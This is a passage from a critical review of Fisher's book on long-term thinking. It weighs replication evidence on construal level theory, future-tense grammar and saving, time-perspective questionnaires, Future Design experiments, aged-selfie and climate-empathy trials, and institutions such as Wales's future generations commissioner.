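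Defenders of the theory have replied. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the project, blames inattentive participants, poor translations, people taking the test in a second language, and weak or confusing instructions. It also presents a new study that does find an effect of time.

Inattention probably isn't the main problem. About a fifth of the people in the time experiment could not correctly say when they had been asked to imagine the activities taking place, but excluding them left the estimate at 0.08. When Calderon and colleagues allowed for the flattering wording, the estimate rose only to 0.12. The complaint about translation is harder to dismiss, although the effect did not vary noticeably between languages. The project also used a single questionnaire, so another measure of abstraction might do better.

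However, other evidence points the same way. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference abstract from the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, reports that 19 of 20 randomly chosen published studies of the theory failed to replicate. The repeat studies had 6,513 participants in total, two and a half times the original number. The typical earlier experiment on distance and abstraction had about 70 participants, but reliably detecting an effect as small as 0.08 takes nearly 5,000.

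Fisher finished his book before these results came out, though a few smaller replications had already given mixed results. It would now be unwise to use the theory to explain why societies neglect the future. Participants in the large replication confirmed that people feel next year is much further off than tomorrow. Abstract thinking was supposed to explain why that feeling matters, but the link between the two looks weak at best. Even a strong link would not have shown that people care less about distant events. For example, a guest who thinks of a wedding as a celebration of love is thinking abstractly, but may care about it more than a guest who is worrying about a taxi.

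### Future tense and saving

Fisher is much more careful about language. He discusses a claim by the economist Keith Chen about how grammar treats the future. English speakers who predict rain have to mark the future, usually with "will", as in "It will rain tomorrow." Linguists call this strong future-time reference. German speakers can say the equivalent of "Tomorrow it rains", which is weak future-time reference. The English rule applies only to predictions, since English speakers can use the present tense to say that a match starts at seven tomorrow.

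Chen (2013), in *The Effect of Language on Economic Behavior*, proposed that speakers who constantly separate the future from the present come to feel that the future is further away, and so prepare for it less. He compared speakers between and within countries, matching people with similar backgrounds. Fisher reports that speakers of weak-future languages were 31 per cent more likely to save and 29 per cent more likely to exercise, and that they retired with 39 per cent more wealth.

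Fisher supports this with a study from Merano (misprinted as "Murano" in the interview with Ivan), a bilingual town in northern Italy. The town is a useful test because Chen, in *The Impact of Language on Economic Behavior*, classes German as a weak-future language and Italian as a strong-future one. In a task similar to the marshmallow test, German-speaking children were more likely to wait than Italian-speaking children. Fisher says the two groups have similar economic circumstances and go to the same schools. But the province runs separate German-language and Italian-language schools, so the children differ in their teachers and classmates as well as their language.

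German-speaking children were the more patient group in Merano but the less patient group in Lamm's comparison with Nso children in Cameroon. These results are compatible because each study compares German speakers with a different group, but grammar evidently has much less influence than whatever made the German and Nso children differ.

A more general difficulty, which anthropologists call Galton's problem, is that languages are not independent cases. German, Dutch and the Scandinavian languages share ancestors and neighbours, and so do their speakers' cultures. If thrift and a weak future tense both spread through northern Europe for unrelated reasons, a statistician who counts each language separately will mistake one historical accident for a pattern.

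Chen helped to test his own result. Language Log's *One for Diogenes* recounts that the linguist Seán Roberts posted a critical analysis online, Chen suggested changes, and Roberts then reported that the link looked more robust than he had first thought. In 2015 the two worked with James Winters on a full reanalysis, *Future Tense and Economic Decisions*, which used survey answers about whether a family had saved money in the past year and allowed for country, language family and region. The odds of saving were about 1.5 times as high for speakers of weak-future languages, but this fell short of significance on the stricter of two tests. When the researchers added newer survey data, the figure dropped to 1.3 and was not significant on either test. The correlation survived some of their other checks. They concluded that experiments would be more useful than further large surveys.

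Experiments have since given Chen's explanation mixed support. In one, bilingual people were more willing to wait for money when researchers addressed them in their weak-future language. But Robertson and colleagues cite at least eight others in which it made no difference whether a choice was in the present or future tense. Their own two studies measured how often English and Dutch speakers used the future tense and how steeply they discounted delayed rewards. English speakers who used it more discounted the future slightly *less*. The researchers suggest that "will" conveys certainty, unlike "may" or "might", and a reward that seems certain is worth waiting for. This counts against the idea that the future tense makes the future seem more distant, but it doesn't prove that saying "will" makes people patient, because the correlations were weak and the researchers didn't assign people to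 use a particular tense.

Fisher's caution is therefore justified. He says it is far from established that language can direct thought, and he told Ivan that "other artefacts could be at play". His advice about wording concerns adjectives such as "far" and "distant", so Chen's work on verb tenses would not support it even if every figure were right.

### Questionnaires and national scores

Fisher uses the Zimbardo Time Perspective Inventory, a questionnaire by the psychologists Philip Zimbardo and John Boyd, to show that people's timeviews differ. People rate how well statements about planning, pleasure, fate and memory describe them. They receive separate scores for a negative and a positive view of the past, for enjoying the present, for feeling helpless in it, and for orientation to the future. Fisher reports that people with high future scores are more likely to floss, eat healthily,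 do well academically and hold pro-environmental attitudes.

Some of these findings are close to circular, because people who describe themselves as planners are found to plan, and someone who likes to appear responsible may exaggerate on both counts. The statements about the future are also largely about meeting deadlines and finishing work before having fun. A finance director who has never missed a quarterly report would probably score very well, even though a focus on quarterly results is the kind of short-term thinking Fisher objects to. The questionnaire can show that people differ in how they see themselves, but not how much they would give up for people born after their death.

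Fisher compares societies using the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who scored countries on several cultural dimensions. One of these, long-term orientation, depends heavily on how much people value thrift and perseverance. Fisher reports that individualist countries such as the United States and Australia score lower on it than collectivist ones such as Japan and China, and suggests that the American outlook may have let corporate short-termism develop unchecked.

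Germany doesn't fit the pattern, because in Hofstede's 2010 scores it was both individualist and among the most long-term countries. Nigeria was near the bottom for long-term orientation, even though Nso children in neighbouring Cameroon had resisted eating a doughnut. A national average is weak evidence about any particular group within a country, and even weaker evidence about causes. Japanese firms may plan further ahead because of Japanese values, or because their banks and shareholders have been more patient, and the scores can't separate the two explanations.

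### From individuals to societies

Even if all five habits are as strong as Fisher believes, a society of people who have them need not neglect the future. Societies decide through parliaments, boards and courts, whose rules can offset people's biases as well as reinforce them. The woman who takes £100 today prefers to wait for £120 when both sums are a year away, so she might vote for a pension contribution that starts next year. Reagan's 1983 Social Security law similarly raised the pension age only after a delay.

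Patient people can also produce short-sighted results. Suppose every fisherman in a village wants to leave enough fish for his grandchildren, but each expects the others to take whatever he leaves. They may empty the bay even though none of them is biased.

Fisher answers that institutions amplify the habits. This is easy to believe about news, where readers notice whatever is loud and alarming and editors who need readers supply more of it. It fits business and politics less well. The managers who cut investment when they had to report more often may have seen the future clearly but feared for the share price. Many of the voters in Jacobs and Matthews's experiment doubted that the promised benefits would arrive. The incentive in the first case and the distrust in the second could lead to short-term choices even without a bias.

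To show amplification, researchers would need to measure the bias and the incentive together. They could, for instance, test how steeply managers discount the future and then see whether the most impatient ones cut investment most when their firms move to quarterly reporting. The studies Fisher cites look at children, savers or firms separately. His explanation of how individual habits of mind could affect public decisions is plausible, but the evidence is stronger for the incentives, and how much the habits add to them is still unknown.

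## The proposed remedies and the trials of them

Fisher's remedies mostly target temporal habits. He thinks people can get better at looking ahead with practice, and he suggests exercises, words and groups to join. Many of the ideas and examples are in the book, but most of the step-by-step advice comes from the guide he later wrote for Psyche.

### What Fisher recommends

In the guide, Fisher suggests imagining a conversation with one's future self, based on eight open questions from the psychologist Hal Hershfield, such as what the older self regrets doing. Fisher also keeps a long-term diary, with entries for his retirement in 2046 and his fiftieth wedding anniversary in 2058, and finds that it makes him more inclined to exercise and eat well. To think about years beyond one's own lifetime, he recommends picturing a child one knows as an old person in 2100, rather than reading about average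 temperatures. He also counts in generations, which makes other centuries seem closer. Someone born in the 1980s is only about 17 generations from Shakespeare.

Temporal windows appear in both the book and the guide. Fisher tries to spend a short while each week looking at something very old, and he points out that even roadworks can expose layers of tarmac and rock.

The book's advice to say "deep" or "long" future is easy to follow, but it rests on the shaky construal level theory. Fisher's advice about media is better founded. He suggests supplementing the daily news with long-run statistics, such as those on Our World in Data, a website that charts changes over decades. These statistics give people information they lack, which can help them even if they become no more patient.

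Fisher also recommends doing these things with other people. Besides religious and Indigenous traditions, his main example in the book is Katie Paterson's *Future Library*. Each year an author hands over a manuscript at a ceremony in a forest north of Oslo, where the trees for the paper are growing. Margaret Atwood wrote the first manuscript. Between 200 and 300 people came to the 2022 ceremony, which Fisher attended. In the guide he adds groups that readers can join, such as the London branch of the Long Now Foundation, which meets monthly in a pub and once a year helps maintain the White Horse of Uffington, a 3,000-year-old chalk figure.

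A group may succeed where a private exercise fails, because people tend to turn up when others expect them. The White Horse would have disappeared under grass long ago if people had stopped scouring it. But those who join a club for long-term thinking are probably long-minded already, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how joining would affect anyone else.

In the closing chapter, Fisher lists nine benefits of the long view. He says it is restorative, helps people find their way, makes the present more meaningful, is accessible to everyone, is democratic, can unify people politically, leads to a healthier media diet, gives a clearer picture of progress and is a source of hope. Most of these benefit people alive now. A man who looks at the stars every week and feels calmer has gained something Fisher promises, even if he gives up nothing for future generations. Most of the trials, however,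 test whether exercises like this make people treat the future better.

### Speaking for people who aren't there

In his New Scientist essay, Fisher cites the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, whose research programme, Future Design, asks people to speak for future generations. In its first experiment, reported in *Negotiating with the future* (2016), Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues put students into groups of three and arranged the groups in chains of five. The first group in each chain could share either 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. If it took the larger sum, the next group's options were both 900 yen lower. If it took the smaller sum, the next group got the same choice. If every group took the larger sum, nothing was left for the fifth.

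In seven of the twelve chains, the researchers told one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of later groups, though that student's own pay still depended on what the present group took. Of the 35 groups with such an advocate, 21 (60 per cent) chose the smaller, sustainable sum, compared with 7 of the 25 groups (28 per cent) without one. The advocates also seem to have persuaded others, since 54 per cent of their fellow members ended up favouring the smaller sum, against 28 per cent of students in groups without an advocate.

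The students gave up real money, although only about 300 yen each (less than £2). The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, because the main test treated the 60 decisions as independent even though each group could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. Only the first group in each chain had no predecessor to influence it. Of these first groups, five of the seven with an advocate chose the smaller sum, compared with one of the five without. The difference is in the direction Saijo would predict, but twelve groups are far too few to settle the matter.

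Kamijo and colleagues also warn that Japanese students may have felt pressure to do what their professors seemed to want. The "future generation" consisted of fellow students in the waiting room who would play within the hour, and giving up £2 for one of them is quite different from giving it up for a stranger in 2100.

Later results were mixed. *Future design* (Saijo, 2025) reports that an advocate made no difference in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where about 30 per cent of groups chose the sustainable option either way. Researchers then asked every participant to imagine being in the next generation and say what the present one should choose, before choosing again as themselves. The sustainable share rose above 80 per cent. In Nepal, the share rose from 64 to 85 per cent when the groups' reasons were to be published and kept for later generations. The Nepali procedure gives people a reason to worry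 about their reputation, so it changes their incentives as well as their outlook.

The most impressive case is Yahaba, a town in northern Japan. In 2015 the town asked some residents to plan for 2060 as present-day citizens and others to imagine that they had travelled to 2060 without ageing. The second group wore festival coats to help them play the part. In a later session on the water supply, the same residents proposed raising water rates, and the town did so. The exercise went well beyond a laboratory game because households had to pay the higher rates. But there was no comparison town, and people who study their water supply might accept higher rates without imagining themselves in 2060. Saijo, who helped to found the programme he is reviewing, acknowledges that its long-term effects need more research.

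Giving future people a voice can also provoke resistance. VoxEU describes an experiment on Demeny voting, in which parents cast extra votes for their children. Participants without children voted more in favour of the current generation under this system than under ordinary voting.

### Aged faces, letters and ancestors

As an example of the conversation with a future self, Fisher gives Hershfield's finding that people put aside more for retirement after seeing their own faces made to look old. Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues reported four studies in *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (2011). In the first, 50 young people looked into a virtual mirror that showed either their present face or an aged one, then imagined receiving $1,000 unexpectedly. Those who had seen the aged face said they would put an average of $172 towards retirement,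 compared with $80 for the others. The difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test. The second study, with 21 participants, found a difference in the same direction that narrowly missed significance.

Hershfield and others later tested the idea on real savers, which is much more informative. Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues (2023), in *Saving for retirement*, randomly divided 48,853 holders of Mexican retirement accounts into two groups. Both received messages encouraging them to save, but one group was also invited to take a selfie and see it aged by about twenty years. More than a quarter of that group did. Over the month, 1.7 per cent of the invited group (412 people) made a one-off contribution, compared with 1.5 per cent of the others (355 people). This is roughly one extra contributor for every 430 people invited.

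Even this small gain needs some caution. The researchers had planned to judge the trial by whether people signed up for regular deposits and whether they made any voluntary contribution at all. Neither measure changed significantly, and the researchers added the analysis of one-off contributions afterwards. The selfies were so cheap that a pension provider might reasonably use them anyway. But Robalino and colleagues also note that participation rises greatly when workers are enrolled automatically and can opt out, an approach that works even on people who never think about being old.

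Saving for one's own retirement is also an easier test than sacrificing something for other people. In the guide, Fisher supports his advice about picturing a particular person with a study by Sabine Pahl and Judith Bauer, *Overcoming the Distance* (2013). Participants saw a slideshow about a fictional young woman harmed by environmental change in 2105, sunburnt and itching after a swim in a polluted sea. Those who took her perspective reported stronger intentions to act, spent longer with information about the environment and picked up more brochures than people in two control groups. Taking a brochure is at least behaviour, but it takes almost no effort.

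When researchers have asked for more, the results have mostly been disappointing. In *Perspective-taking with affected others to promote climate change mitigation*, Koessler, Heinz and Engel (2023) asked 557 people in Germany to consider someone harmed by climate change. Taking that person's perspective made participants value the person more, but it didn't make them more likely to donate, sign a petition or approve of climate policies. People with an empathetic disposition did more for the climate. Perhaps years of considering others have an effect that ten minutes doesn't, or perhaps empathetic people differ in other ways.

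Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) came even closer to Fisher's exercise in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*. They gave American parents either a factual report on two possible climates in 2050 or a pair of AI-written letters describing the same futures, in the voice of a future stranger or of the parent's own child, grown up. Among the 1,654 parents who read about both futures, the letters increased empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for a climate policy package or on willingness to donate a 50-cent bonus. Letters in the child's voice worked no better than letters in a stranger's.

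The donation result doesn't rule out a modest effect, since the estimates were slightly positive and an increase of nine or ten percentage points was within the margin of error. The letter groups were also smaller than the report group, apparently because more of their members didn't open both letters. The parents who did open both were presumably more interested, which should have made an effect easier to find.

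The largest test is a tournament that Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published in 2024, with about 59,000 participants in 63 countries. It compared eleven short interventions, several of which resemble Fisher's exercises. Writing a letter to a child who would read it as an adult raised support for climate policy by 2.6 per cent, more than any other intervention. Making climate change feel closer strengthened belief in it by 2.3 per cent. The researchers also offered to plant real trees for participants who worked through pages of tedious number-checking. None of the interventions made people do more of this work, and several made them do less, perhaps because the intervention had already used up their patience.

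Fisher also suggests asking what our grandparents' generation did to make our present lives possible. Hanne Watkins and Geoffrey Goodwin found in *Reflecting on Sacrifices Made by Past Generations Increases a Sense of Obligation* that thinking about such sacrifices made people feel grateful and more obliged to future generations. But Medical Xpress (2019) quotes them warning that this sense of obligation did not substantially affect environmental attitudes or motivation, and a summary reposted by Big Think reports discouraging results on donations too.

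Lisa Zaval and colleagues found in *How Will I Be Remembered?* (2015) that people gave more to an environmental charity when prompted to think about the legacy they wanted to leave. Fisher recommends a similar exercise, in which you imagine a child you know turning 90 and raising a toast to something you did. These methods can affect behaviour, but they change what people say much more reliably than what they give up.

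Fisher could fairly object that he recommends regular practice, while most of these experiments tested a single short session and measured its effects straight away. But this also means that his own advice is largely untested. A proper trial would have people do the exercises every week for a year and then look at their savings, donations and votes some time after they had stopped.

### The missing policies

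One academic reviewer observed that the book offers no concrete policies for individuals or governments facing existential risks, and compared it with *The Good Ancestor* (2020) by the philosopher Roman Krznaric. Krznaric also wants to change how people think, but he proposes institutions as well. Official guardians would represent people too young to vote or not yet born, and citizens' assemblies, drawn by lot from everyone aged twelve and over, would keep the guardians in check. He would make the large-scale destruction of nature an international crime and give cities more power to govern themselves. His economic proposals include taxing shares according to how long investors hold them.

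Fisher's best defence is that he set out to help people find a long view that suits them, not to propose a political programme. A Shinto priest and a geologist are unlikely to share the same long view, and a political programme might put off readers who would otherwise look further ahead for their own reasons. A rule such as a tax on short-term shareholding also will not pass unless enough legislators and voters care about its purpose, so a change of outlook could come first and better incentives could follow.

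That is plausible, but it fits awkwardly with Fisher's account of temporal stresses. In the Psyche guide, Fisher retells the sociologist Robert Jackall's description of managers who "milk" a factory. A new manager meets steep targets by overworking the staff and wearing out the machines, then wins promotion and leaves the next manager to deal with the damage. Fisher advises people at work to distinguish day-to-day tactics from next year's strategy and the longer-term mission. But this manager, like the politician with coal-mining voters, is responding to an incentive, and imagining the factory in 2050 would not change it. The manager might act differently if the board held back half the bonus until the machines had lasted five years.

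The exercises could still matter if board members did them, since boards decide how to pay managers. Fisher's remedies therefore seem most useful for people who can change the rules, but he addresses the remedies mainly to individuals going about their daily lives.

### The Welsh commissioner

Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. It also created a commissioner to speak for people not yet born. Krznaric cites the post as an example of a guardian, and Fisher mentions the appointment of a second commissioner in December 2022 as a sign of growing political concern for future people.

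Wales's future generations commissioner can review what public bodies do and make recommendations, and the bodies must publish a response, but the commissioner cannot overrule them. As evidence of the office's influence, supporters often cite the M4 relief road, a planned motorway around Newport that the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed and the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, said he would have rejected the road on cost alone, although he also gave more weight to environmental harm than the planning inspector had. Howe may have influenced his view of the environmental harm, but it is hard to give her much credit for a decision he would have made anyway.

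In the same year, a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use the Act to challenge a school closure, and described its duty as deliberately vague. The Auditor General for Wales reviewed the Act's first decade in *No Time to Lose* (2025) and concluded that it had influenced public bodies but was not driving the system-wide change its makers intended. It is much harder to judge whether the Act will make Welsh people better off in 2050, since their lives can't be compared with what they would have been without it.

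The Welsh case partly supports Fisher's argument, because politicians who cared about the long term created a new institution. But that institution left most of the temporal stresses in place. Ministers still face elections and annual budgets, and they can decline the commissioner's advice with few consequences.

More power would not necessarily solve the problem. In 2001, Israel created a parliamentary commissioner for future generations, who could demand information from the government and ask for time to examine bills. Some members of parliament came to resent the interference, and parliament did not appoint a successor when the first commissioner's five-year term ended.
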